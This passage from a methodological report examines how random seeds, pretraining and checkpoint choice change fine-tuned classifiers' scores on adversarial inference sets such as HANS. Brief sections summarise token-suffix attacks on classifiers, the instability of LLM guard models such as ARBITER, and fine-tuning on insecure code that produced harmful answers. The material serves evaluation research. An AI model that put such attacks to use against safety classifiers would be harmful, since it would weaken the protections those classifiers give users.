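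| Test set | Items | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large | XLNet-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (standard) | 9,815 | 84.7 ± 0.24 | 90.0 ± 0.17 | 89.5 ± 0.20 |
| SNLI-hard (SNLI without the easily guessed items) | 3,261 | 81.3 ± 0.40 | 84.4 ± 0.30 | 83.6 ± 0.30 |
| Stress Test, spelling | 8,243 | 76.9 ± 0.28 | 85.7 ± 0.22 | 84.3 ± 0.32 |
| HANS, all items | 30,000 | 62.3 ± 1.51 | 75.9 ± 0.99 | 75.8 ± 1.22 |
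| Stress Test, negation | 9,815 | 55.4 ± 0.65 | 60.0 ± 2.04 | 60.5 ± 3.25 |
| Stress Test, numbers | 7,596 | 39.0 ± 3.76 | 61.3 ± 5.25 | 62.1 ± 3.63 |

Some adversarial test sets give stable scores. Models score lower on the spelling set and SNLI-hard than on MNLI, but their scores are almost as steady between runs. Zhou and colleagues trace the greater variation on other test sets to groups of similar items whose answers change together from run to run.

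Larger models' scores did not generally vary less between runs. On the numerical set, the standard deviation was higher for the larger model with BERT (4.20, against 3.76 for the smaller) and RoBERTa (5.25 against 3.39), but lower with XLNet (3.63 against 4.31). With ten runs per model, chance could produce differences of this size.

In the invented example from the first section, classifier A leads classifier B by 1.4 points. If both are BERT-base classifiers from the same training method, and their scores follow a bell curve with the standard deviations in the table, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single run. On HANS this is $1.51 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.1$ points, so about half of all such pairs would show a gap of 1.4 points or more in either direction, and a lead of that size is unremarkable. On MNLI it is 0.34 points,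 so a gap of 1.4 would almost never occur between such pairs and is strong evidence of a real difference.

Comparisons between different models have the same problem. RoBERTa-large and XLNet-large have almost equal means on the numerical set, 61.3 and 62.1. If many researchers each trained both models once, about four in ten would find a gap of 5 points or more, and they would not agree on which model was ahead. Some gaps are far too large to come from variation between runs. RoBERTa-large leads BERT-base by 13.6 points on HANS, where neither has a standard deviation above 1.6, so one run of each would almost certainly rank them correctly.

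The 4-point range on HANS is compatible with the 66-point range that McCoy and colleagues found for subject-object swaps, because the first figure is for all 30,000 items, which dilutes the instability on some of them. The lexical overlap items where the shortcut fails make up a sixth of HANS. In the 100 runs of McCoy and colleagues, accuracy on these items had a standard deviation of 12 points, which alone would contribute 2 points to the standard deviation of the overall score. Zhou and colleagues, who used more training data, measured a similar overall standard deviation of 1.51 points.

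### Normalised deviations

Test sets differ in size, and a larger set should give a steadier score if all else is equal. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a normalised deviation, which compares each test set $D$ with MNLI:

$$\frac{\text{SD}(D)}{\text{SD}(\text{MNLI})}\times\sqrt{\frac{\text{size}(D)}{\text{size}(\text{MNLI})}}$$

The first factor compares the two standard deviations. The second corrects for size, assuming that each answer varies independently of the others. Under that assumption, the standard deviation of accuracy is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. A value of 1 means that, after correcting for size, accuracy varies as much between runs on this set as it does on MNLI.

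For BERT-base, the standard deviation of scores across training runs is about 6.3 times as large on HANS as on MNLI. HANS has about three times as many items, so its scores should have varied less, and correcting for this difference in size raises the ratio to about 11. The highest ratio in the study is 27.38, for RoBERTa-large on the numerical set, and the same model's ratio on the spelling set is 1.20. The paper's introduction gives the largest "variance" as 27 times that of the standard set, but this figure is a ratio of standard deviations.

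The normalised values are useful for comparing test sets for one model, but they can mislead in comparisons between models. RoBERTa-base and XLNet-base have similar standard deviations on HANS, 1.02 and 1.08 points, but their normalised values are 15.42 and 6.60. The normalised values differ because RoBERTa-base had an unusually small standard deviation on MNLI, 0.12 points compared with 0.28 for XLNet-base. A standard deviation from ten runs is a rough estimate, with an error of about a quarter in either direction, and dividing by a small one magnifies the error.

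Zhou and colleagues conclude that the same test sets are unstable for every model. This holds for the six pretrained models, but the simpler version of ESIM is an exception on HANS, with a normalised deviation of only 0.82. Its ten runs averaged 49.89% with a standard deviation of 0.15. That average is almost exactly the score for always answering "entailment", so ESIM probably relied on the shortcuts in every run, and its low standard deviation is not a sign of robustness.

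The researchers found a milder form of the problem in reading comprehension, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. They trained BERT-base on SQuAD, a standard dataset for this task, and tested it on the original passages and on two altered sets, in which other researchers had added a distracting sentence to each passage. The standard deviation of F1 was 0.13 points on the original passages and 0.57 and 0.48 on the altered sets. After the correction for size, the values for the altered sets were 2.61 and 1.58 times the value for SQuAD. XLNet-base's scores varied no more on one of the altered sets than on SQuAD.

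The scores also varied a lot within a single run. Zhou and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 training steps. Accuracy on MNLI rose smoothly, but accuracy on the numerical set could change sharply from one checkpoint to the next. Stopping training slightly earlier or later can therefore change the score much as a new seed would.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

In both studies, every BERT run of a given size started from the same pretrained weights. Pretraining is also partly random, and McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating it for each run would make the classifiers vary even more.

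The 25 BERT models of Sellam and colleagues make it possible to check. Each of the 25 had its own pretraining seed, and the researchers fine-tuned each one five times for every task. They then compared the answers of two kinds of pairs. In the first, both classifiers came from the same pretrained model but had different fine-tuning seeds. In the second, both seeds were different. The share of examples on which the two classifiers agreed was:

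| Test set | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film review sentiment (standard) | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| MNLI (standard) | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, all items | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS, non-entailment items only | 88.3% | 81.9% |

On MNLI, agreement between pairs with the same pretraining seed is 93.6%, very close to the 93.1% that McCoy and colleagues found with the original BERT. A different pretraining seed lowers agreement on every set, and the drop is larger on the non-entailment half of HANS (6.4 points) than on MNLI (3.5 points). Sellam and colleagues conclude that pretraining matters more on data unlike the training data. This is true in absolute terms, but the relative increase in disagreement is about 55% on both sets, from 6.4% to 9.9% on MNLI and from 11.7% to 18.1% on HANS.

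How often two classifiers disagree sets only an upper limit on the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on 18% of the items, their accuracies can differ by up to 18 points, or be equal if each is right on half of those items. Disagreements mostly cancel out on MNLI, but not on the non-entailment half of HANS, where accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

Sellam and colleagues found a stronger effect on a different task. They measured gender bias in systems that work out which person a pronoun refers to, using the correlation between the systems' choices and the gender balance of occupations. They trained five such systems on each pretrained model and averaged the five results. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.11, compared with about 0.05 if the pretraining seed had made no difference. Over many more runs, two of the pretrained models scored 0.37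 and 0.57. The choice of pretrained model accounted for most of the variation, which extra fine-tuning runs on a single pretrained model could not have revealed.

Researchers rarely repeat pretraining because it takes so much computation. Each of the 25 models took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. A typical comparison instead fine-tunes one public model with both the old and the new method. This is sensible because neither method can then benefit from a luckier pretraining run, but it tests the methods only on that model. If the new method corrects a weakness peculiar to that model, the gap between the methods could shrink or disappear with another pretraining seed, even if it was stable over a hundred fine-tuning seeds.

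### Runs that fail outright

Scores on standard test sets sometimes vary more between runs than they do on MNLI. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds and used the standard test sets for 13 tasks from GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. They call their measure of spread a variance, but the formula includes a square root, so the figures are standard deviations and can be compared directly with those above.

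The standard deviation of accuracy across training runs was 0.07 points on QQP, a task of detecting duplicate questions that has more than 360,000 training examples, and below 1.2 points on most of the other tasks. But it was 12.83 points on COPA, where the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect after training on only 400 examples, and 12.21 and 18.22 points on two other SuperGLUE tasks.

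A standard deviation this large describes the runs poorly. On MultiRC, where the model judges whether a proposed answer to a question is right, recall averaged 68.2% with a standard deviation of 38.2 points. Four runs with a recall of about 85% and a fifth with zero would give almost exactly these figures. The average accuracy of 79.0% and its standard deviation of 12.2 points fit the same pattern, with four runs near 84% and one near 57%. The study does not list the five results, but most likely four runs worked and one learned to answer "no" to everything, in which case no run was close to the average.

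The inference task RTE is part of both GLUE and SuperGLUE, and the two versions gave very different results:

| RTE setup | Training examples | Learning rate | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 2,490 | 0.00001 | 84.0% | 0.47 |
| SuperGLUE | 2,500 | 0.00002 | 69.6% | 18.22 |

The two setups used nearly the same task, model and amount of training data. The learning rate was twice as high in the second, which probably made some runs fail, but the test examples also differed and the researchers did not vary the learning rate alone. A standard deviation across runs applies to the settings it was measured under, and one taken from another paper may be wrong by a factor of almost forty.

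Zhou, Savova and Wang found only a weak correlation of −0.25 between the amount of training data and the spread. With 13 tasks and different learning rates, they could have detected only a strong effect of training size. They also found no seed that was better across tasks, despite a common belief that 42 is a lucky choice.

They also measured how often two runs gave the same answer. On the GLUE version of RTE, the runs' accuracies differed by less than a point, but two runs still disagreed on about 7% of the examples, similar to the rate on MNLI. Their figure for MRPC, a paraphrase task, cannot be correct. They report that both classifiers in a pair were right on only 52.3% of the examples, and take this as a sign that similar accuracies can hide unstable answers. But average accuracy was 90.3%, and two classifiers that are each wrong on about 10% of the examples must both be right on at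 least about 80%.

### Classifiers under attack

When researchers run a new attack on every classifier, changing the seed changes both the classifier and the texts the attack produces. Howe and colleagues included this variation in their 2025 study of whether larger models are harder to attack. They fine-tuned classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion. In the main attack, a program adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text and repeatedly replaces them with others that push the classifier towards the wrong label. For each model size, the researchers plotted the median, lowest and highest attack success rates over at least three seeds. They used the same sample of training examples for every seed.

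Without training against attacks, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the median success rate of attacks fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to less than 20% for the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. Accuracy before the attack was of little use in predicting these results. Even the worst run of the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of the spam examples correctly.

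Three runs are enough to recognise a fall from almost 100% to less than 20%, but not to rank models that are close together. If size had no effect and each model had exactly three runs, there would still be a one in ten chance, for any two models, that all three runs of one were better than all three of the other. Ten model sizes form 45 pairs, so about four or five pairs would be separated this way by chance. The reversal on spam is therefore weak evidence that the larger of those two models is truly less robust. It better supports Howe and colleagues' more modest conclusion that one can't count on size to make a classifier more robust.

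Some bands in their plots don't show variation between runs. For the one task in which the model writes an answer instead of choosing a label, the band is a 95% interval for the uncertainty from testing a limited number of prompts. In one test of whether protection against one attack carries over to another, the researchers used only one seed because moving the added text to the beginning of the prompt made the attack require much more computation.

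On several tasks, five rounds of training on attacked examples cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. A drop of 70 points is clear even without a precise estimate of the variation between seeds, which would be needed to interpret a difference of 2 points.

### What varies when a guard model is retrained

Modern guard models involve more random choices than a BERT classifier. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes ARBITER, a guard model built from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, Llama writes the best argument that a prompt is safe, the best argument that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. The researchers then fine-tune the same model on these texts and the correct labels using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They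 also randomize the order of the two arguments so that the model does not learn to prefer the first.

A full repetition of this method would include writing new reasoning texts as well as retraining, because runs trained on the same texts would share the same accidents of wording. Islam and colleagues trained three versions of ARBITER, but each on a different dataset, so differences between the three reflect the data as well as chance and cannot be used to estimate the run-to-run standard deviation. All three also start from the same pretrained Llama, so they represent a single pretraining run, as do the 100 classifiers of McCoy and colleagues.

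The inference results suggest that retraining a guard model could change its score most on a set of harmless prompts with unsafe-looking cues. Such a set is closer to a single category of HANS, and a run that learns to rely on those cues would get many of the prompts wrong at once. A benchmark that mixes many kinds of prompts resembles MNLI, or at worst HANS as a whole, and its total score could be steady even if the answers to one kind of prompt were not. A small standard deviation on a mixed benchmark would therefore not show that the answers to each kind of prompt are steady. This is an extrapolation from models of 2019 and 2020, and guard models with far more pretraining may vary less.

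### The measurements compared

The following table lists the main results. Unless otherwise noted, only the fine-tuning seed changed between runs. The ranges are not directly comparable, because a range grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the best and worst runs averages 1.7 standard deviations for three runs, 3.1 for ten and 5.0 for a hundred.

| Study and model | Test set | Runs | Spread of accuracy |
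|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues, BERT-base | MNLI (standard) | 100 | 83.6% to 84.8% |
| McCoy and colleagues, BERT-base | HANS, lexical overlap, non-entailment | 100 | 5% to 55%; standard deviation 12 points |
| McCoy and colleagues, BERT-base | HANS, subject-object swaps | 100 | 0% to 66.2%; standard deviation 17 points |
| Zhou and colleagues (2020), BERT-base | MNLI (standard) | 10 | Standard deviation 0.24 points |
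| Zhou and colleagues (2020), BERT-base | HANS, all items | 10 | Standard deviation 1.51 points |
| Zhou and colleagues (2020), RoBERTa-large | Stress Test, numbers | 10 | Standard deviation 5.25 points |
| Sellam and colleagues, BERT-base, new pretraining seeds | HANS, non-entailment | 5 for each pretraining seed | Range of nearly 20 points |
| Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), RoBERTa-large | QQP (standard) | 5 | Standard deviation 0.07 points |
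| Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), RoBERTa-large | RTE (standard), GLUE setup | 5 | Standard deviation 0.47 points |
| Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), RoBERTa-large | RTE (standard), SuperGLUE setup | 5 | Standard deviation 18.22 points |

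## Why some adversarial test sets vary more than others

Scores on HANS and the numerical part of the Stress Test vary far more between runs than scores on MNLI, mainly because the answers to many of their items change together from run to run. This happens when the items depend on the same rule and the training data don't determine whether a classifier learns it. The number of items doesn't explain the difference in variation.

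### Splitting the variance of a score

Zhou and colleagues split the variance of accuracy (the square of its standard deviation) into two parts. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a run gets item $i$ right and 0 if it gets the item wrong. The run's accuracy on $N$ items is the mean of these values:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i$$

The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances of every item with every item. An item's covariance with itself is its variance, and each pair of different items comes up twice. Dividing by $N^2$, because accuracy is a mean, gives

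$$\text{Var}(\text{Acc}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\text{Var}(C_i)}_{\text{independent term}} + \underbrace{\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(C_i, C_j)}_{\text{covariance term}}$$

The independent term measures how much each answer varies across runs on its own. If a share $p$ of the runs gets an item right, the item's variance is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when all runs agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. The covariance term measures how much answers vary together. Two items have positive covariance if they tend to be right in the same runs, and negative covariance if one tends to be right when the other is wrong.

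Suppose a test set has ten items and half the runs get each item right. If the items change independently between runs, the covariance term is zero and the variance is 10 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.025, which gives a standard deviation of about 16 points. Most runs score between 30% and 70%. If all ten items change together, every run scores either 0% or 100%, as it would on a single item. The independent term is still 0.025, but each of the 45 pairs now has a covariance of 0.25, which adds 2 × 45 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.225. The variance is therefore 0.25 and the standard deviation is 50 points.

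As the test set grows, the independent term shrinks, because it sums $N$ variances and divides by $N^2$. But the covariance term sums nearly $N^2$ covariances before dividing by $N^2$, so it stays about the same if the new items are as closely related as the old ones.

### How many independent items a test set is worth

Zhou and colleagues estimated both terms from their ten runs of BERT-base. The table gives the square root of each term, in percentage points. Only the squares add up, so for MNLI 0.18² + 0.16² ≈ 0.24². The last column is calculated from their figures.

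| Test set | Items | Total | Independent | Covariance | Worth in independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (standard) | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 | about 5,500 |
| Stress Test, spelling | 8,243 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.15 | about 5,100 |
| SNLI-hard | 3,261 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 | about 1,800 |
| EQUATE, natural sources | 1,384 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 | about 1,100 |
| Stress Test, negation | 9,815 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.63 | about 670 |
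| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 | about 130 |
| Stress Test, numbers | 7,596 | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 | about 60 |

Individual answers change no more often on HANS than on MNLI. The average variance of a single answer, calculated by multiplying the independent variance by the number of items, is about 0.03 on both sets. Scores vary more on HANS because its answers tend to change in the same direction, so the changes don't largely cancel out as they do on MNLI.

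The last column gives the number of unrelated items, each as changeable as the average item in the set, that would produce the same run-to-run standard deviation:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N \times \left(\frac{\text{independent}}{\text{total}}\right)^2 = 30{,}000 \times \left(\frac{0.10}{1.51}\right)^2 \approx 130 \text{ for HANS}$$

Because the 0.10 is rounded, the result could be anywhere from about 120 to 145 items. The small number of runs adds more uncertainty than the rounding. If scores follow a normal distribution, ten runs are compatible with anything from about 40 to 280 items, and even 280 is less than 1% of HANS.

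Very little correlation between items is enough to cause this. HANS has about 450 million pairs of items, and the average covariance of a pair is less than 1% of the average variance of an item. But there are so many pairs that their covariances together contribute more than 200 times as much variance as the independent term.

Adding more items from the same templates would therefore not make the score more stable. Doubling HANS to 60,000 items would lower the independent part of the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.07 points and leave the total at 1.51. Cutting it to 3,000 items would raise the total only to about 1.54. In the natural part of EQUATE, a collection of inference items about quantities, most of the variance is independent, so doubling it with similarly varied items would lower the standard deviation from 0.66 to about 0.5. These figures cover only variation between runs. Similar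 items also increase the uncertainty from testing on a particular sample of texts, so clustered standard errors are needed.

Zhou and colleagues trace the covariance to how people build the sets. They plotted the correlation between BERT's answers to pairs of items over the course of training. Correlations were low throughout MNLI, but HANS had clear blocks of strongly correlated items that matched its templates. They also cite a pair with the highest covariance in HANS, 0.278, but this is weaker evidence. It is the largest value that ten runs can produce, and it occurs when two items are right in the same five runs and wrong in the other five. Two unrelated items that are each right in five runs would match perfectly once in 252 times, so many such matches would arise by chance among 450 million pairs.

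The comparison within EQUATE adds little independent support. Both parts test reasoning about quantities, and the standard deviation is 0.66 points on items from natural sources and 3.47 on synthetic ones. But the synthetic part includes the numerical items from the Stress Test, which make up about 90% of it, judging by the sizes of the two sets, so the two unstable results largely reflect the same items.

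Automatic construction also does not always make a test set unstable. A program introduced the errors in the spelling set, but the set is equivalent to almost as many independent items as MNLI. Its sentences come from MNLI and differ in topic, wording and structure, whereas HANS items from the same template differ only in a few nouns and verbs.

### What the training data leave open

When test items are correlated, one change in a classifier's behaviour can alter thousands of answers. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) attribute differences in behaviour between runs of the same training method to underspecification, meaning that many different solutions do equally well on the standard data, and which one a run reaches depends on arbitrary choices such as the seed.

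For example, few MNLI items contradict the lexical overlap shortcut, so training barely favours a classifier that analyses the sentence over one that follows the shortcut. The two score almost the same on MNLI and differ only on sets such as HANS.

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each model 20 times on MNLI. The resulting 100 classifiers scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard MNLI set, but their scores on HANS and most parts of the Stress Test were much more spread out. The researchers then checked whether classifiers that ranked higher on MNLI also ranked higher on the adversarial sets. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and zero when they are unrelated, was 0.07 for HANS, 0.17 for negation and 0.18 for numbers. With 100 classifiers, none of these is clearly different from zero. The correlation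 was 0.40 for spelling, one of the sets where scores varied little. This fits the explanation, since a misspelled MNLI item still requires mostly the same abilities as the original.

Correlations between the adversarial sets were also weak. HANS had correlations between −0.1 and 0.2 with the parts of the Stress Test, so a run that did well on one did not generally do better on the other. Training seems to leave many separate behaviors undetermined, and a seed that leads to a good outcome for one behavior can lead to a bad outcome for another.

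The same pattern appeared when classifiers scored how similar two sentences are. The researchers used pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" for many professions, and measured how strongly the similarity scores correlated with the real share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across classifiers, while performance on the task itself stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Performance was only weakly related to reliance on the stereotype, which suggests that a classifier doesn't need the stereotype to perform well.

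### Do runs fall into separate groups?

If runs learn different rules, it may be possible to sort them by rule. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tried this with the 100 BERT classifiers that McCoy and colleagues had trained. They took the weights of two classifiers, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and mixed them in different proportions:

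$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Juneja and colleagues then measured the loss of each mixture, the quantity that training minimises, on standard MNLI examples. If the loss stays low all the way from one classifier to the other, both are in the same low-loss region, or basin. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. They used the height of the largest barrier as the distance between two classifiers and grouped the classifiers by that distance, without using any HANS items.

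Juneja and colleagues found one group of 88 classifiers and another of 12. The two groups had similar average accuracy on MNLI (84.4% and 83.9%), but on the lexical overlap items where the shortcut fails, the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller group 9.6%. The smaller group did better, however, on constituent items where the shortcut fails. A classifier has to recognise clauses to follow the constituent shortcut, so they conclude that the larger group had learned something about sentence structure and the smaller group treated sentences more like unordered collections of words.

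The difference between the two groups of runs is real, but group membership explains only about 30% of the variance in accuracy on the lexical overlap items, as calculated from the groups' sizes, means and standard deviations. Within the larger group, accuracy on these items still had a standard deviation of 11.0 points, close to the 12 points for all 100 classifiers.

Results on other tasks are weaker still. Two groups of classifiers that recognise duplicate questions differed by only 1.2 F1 points on PAWS-QQP, an adversarial set of questions with rearranged words, and by 0.7 points on the standard set. In a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, one of the two groups contained only one of the 48 classifiers.

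Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups among RoBERTa classifiers. Yet RoBERTa's scores on HANS and the numerical set also vary far more between runs than its scores on MNLI, so scores can vary without separate groups. The underspecification explanation doesn't require such groups, because a classifier can rely on a shortcut to any degree.

The analysis also shows why a total score can vary less than its parts. For each of the three HANS shortcuts, classifiers that did better on items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer tended to do worse on items where it gives the right one. Because of this negative covariance, the differences partly cancel in an average over both kinds of item. The 1.51 points for HANS as a whole therefore understate how much the classifiers' behaviour varies.

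### Experiments that control what training leaves open

The BERT studies observe differences between runs but do not control how far the training data determine which rule a model learns. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) does control this, using small language models trained from scratch on artificial sentences. In one task, the model turns a statement into a question. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, while a simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Both rules work for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the simpler rule produces an ungrammatical question that starts with "Doesn't".

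All the questions in the training data were compatible with both rules. The models were also trained to copy statements, and Qin and colleagues varied which statements they copied. They trained 50 models with different seeds on each version of the data, and every model scored 100% on standard test items. When none of the copied statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as the second unicorn sentence does, all 50 models failed to learn the correct rule. When all the statements had one, most models learned it. When only some did, some runs ended at 100% and others at 0% on items where the rules give different answers, and others kept changing during training without settling on either rule.

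This is the most direct support for the explanation, because changing the data also changed the variation between seeds. The models had only four or six layers and a vocabulary of 72 words, so the clean split between 0% and 100% may not carry over to classifiers built on pretrained language models. The BERT scores on HANS are spread much more evenly.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar split on an addition task, where some runs succeeded on longer numbers and others failed. Increasing the model's size gradually raised the probability of success. A researcher with only one or two seeds per size would mostly see the more common outcome, and might mistake the point where success becomes more common than failure for a sudden gain in ability.

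The pretraining seed can also affect how a model generalizes after fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small models on statements about the relative positions of cities, changing only the seed. The models' final losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new geometry task with cities from either the Americas or the rest of the world, and tested it on questions that combined the two. Accuracy on these questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Most models, including those that failed on the combined questions, did well on new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning.

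Yang and Park then tested whether a model's internal representations affect its accuracy on the combined questions. They trained two poor models to imitate the representations of one of the best, which raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%. When the two models were trained to imitate its outputs instead, their predictions moved closer to the better model's, but their accuracy stayed at about 7%. Copying representations also helped in real language models from the Pythia family. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers on familiar text but learn different things from fine-tuning.

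In this experiment, the pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed for most models, but not for BERT-large on HANS. The statistics from D'Amour and colleagues imply that the pretraining seed accounted for about a sixth of the variance on HANS, but more than half on the spelling set. The task evidently affects which stage matters more.

Other recent work suggests that pretraining is more consistent across runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters and found highly consistent training dynamics, apart from a few outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the next-word predictions of larger models became more alike across seeds late in training, while those of the smallest never did. Similar predictions are only weak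 evidence that larger models also vary less after fine-tuning, since Yang and Park were able to make two models' predictions more alike without changing how well the weaker one generalised.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the outcome of fine-tuning can depend on when pretraining stops. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints of a language model more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, and others slightly less likely.

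### Hard sets with steady scores

A test set can be difficult without being unstable. BERT-base averages about 60% on the natural part of EQUATE, far below its 85% on MNLI, but its accuracy there is steady because the items come from varied real-world sources, and a run that misreads one item does little better or worse on the others. SNLI-hard is steady for a similar reason, since it is drawn from the SNLI test set and its sentences are as varied as those of a standard set. Removing the items that a classifier can easily guess makes the set harder, but it doesn't make the remaining items depend on a single rule.

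Very similar items can also produce steady scores if every run classifies them the same way. Across the 100 runs of McCoy and colleagues, accuracy never exceeded 2% on sentences such as "The senators paid in the office danced", which does not entail that the senators paid in the office. An item that every run gets wrong, or that every run gets right, has no variance across runs and so cannot covary with other items.

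Scores on a set of similar items vary widely between runs only if the runs differ on the rule that the items share. It is hard to predict which rules those will be. Passives and subject-object swaps both test whether a classifier can tell who did what to whom, and a classifier that relies on shared words gets both wrong. Yet every run failed on passives, while success on swaps depended on the seed.

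## How hyperparameters, model selection and other settings change the score

Averaging over many seeds reduces the variation they cause, but it doesn't remove the effect of a setting that all the runs share. If one method's settings suit the test set better, all of its runs score higher, and adding seeds only makes the misleading gap look more certain. A setting can also change the score more than a seed does. Choosing different checkpoints from BERT runs raised average accuracy on the numerical part of the Stress Test by 7 points, about twice the standard deviation between runs.

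### Training length and learning rate

Fine-tuning BERT-large on a small dataset often fails outright, and the classifier ends up no better than one that always gives the most common label. In *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) traced these failures to the first part of training. The usual recipe makes three passes through the data with a peak learning rate of 0.00002. It uses Adam, an algorithm that sets the size of each change to the weights, but leaves out a part of Adam called bias correction. With the usual constants, bias correction multiplies the learning rate at step $t$ by

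$$\frac{\sqrt{1-0.999^t}}{1-0.9^t}$$

This factor is about 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000, so without it the early steps are several times larger. In the failed runs, the gradients (the values used to update the weights) almost vanished in the lower layers, and the training loss stayed at the level of random guessing.

Mosbach and colleagues put bias correction back and trained for 20 passes, with the same peak learning rate. They compared the two recipes over 25 seeds on the standard development sets of three tasks:

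| Task and measure | Mean, usual recipe | Mean, new recipe | Standard deviation, usual | Standard deviation, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, accuracy | 50.9 | 67.3 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| MRPC, F1 | 84.0 | 90.3 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| CoLA (grammatical or not), correlation × 100 | 45.6 | 62.1 | 25.6 | 1.8 |

Always predicting the most common label scores 53% on RTE, so the typical run under the usual recipe had learned nothing useful. A paper that trained its own method with the new recipe but took the BERT baseline from an older paper would report a 16-point lead on RTE even if the method had no effect.

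Mosbach and colleagues found that failed runs depended on the number of training steps, rather than on the size of the training set, which earlier researchers had mostly blamed. When they cut three training sets to 1,000 examples and trained for three passes, many more runs failed. When they trained on the smaller sets for as many steps as on the full data, the failures almost disappeared. This fits the weak correlation between training-set size and spread that Zhou, Savova and Wang found across 13 tasks.

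Mosbach and colleagues didn't test any adversarial sets, and their remedy probably wouldn't reduce the spread on HANS much. It mainly prevents failed runs, but McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT-base classifiers varied widely on HANS even though none of those runs had failed. Mosbach and colleagues also saw no instability in BERT-base on the standard sets. They describe a second kind of variation, in which runs with almost the same training loss score differently on new examples, and the spread on HANS looks much more like this kind. Longer training could still raise or lower the average HANS score, but results on standard sets don't show which.

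### Which checkpoint counts as the result

A training run produces many checkpoints, and the experimenter reports the score of one, usually the one with the highest accuracy on the standard development set. This method finds a good checkpoint for an adversarial set only if accuracy on the two sets rises and falls together during training.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the checkpoints that do best on standard test sets also do best on adversarial ones. Within each BERT run, they ranked the checkpoints by accuracy on every test set, then correlated the rankings and averaged over seeds. The correlation between MNLI and SNLI, both standard sets, was above 0.95. Correlations between the standard and adversarial sets were much lower, especially for the numerical and word-overlap parts of the Stress Test. Accuracy on the numerical set also changes sharply between neighbouring checkpoints,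 so choosing a checkpoint by its standard accuracy does little to control which of those very different scores a paper reports.

They then tried a rule that nobody could use on a truly unseen test set. They split each adversarial set, chose the checkpoint on 80% of the items and tested it on the other 20%:

| Test set | Mean, chosen on MNLI | Mean, chosen on adversarial items | Standard deviation, MNLI | Standard deviation, adversarial |
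|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.6 | 64.3 | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| Stress Test, numbers | 41.1 | 48.2 | 3.49 | 2.64 |
| Stress Test, word overlap | 59.9 | 66.0 | 0.88 | 2.70 |
| Stress Test, antonyms | 62.9 | 67.2 | 1.60 | 1.83 |
| Stress Test, negation | 55.5 | 56.5 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Stress Test, spelling | 77.3 | 77.4 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The averages rose, some by a lot, but the spread did not reliably shrink. It fell on the numerical set and tripled on the word-overlap set. Zhou and colleagues conclude that poor checkpoint choice is only part of the problem, and that different seeds produce models with different abilities.

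Part of the gain may come from the similarity between the 80% and 20% portions. Unless all items from a HANS template stay on the same side of the split, choosing on the 80% is almost the same as choosing on the 20%. Zhou and colleagues warn that these sets are easy to overfit and advise against treating scores on them as benchmark results.

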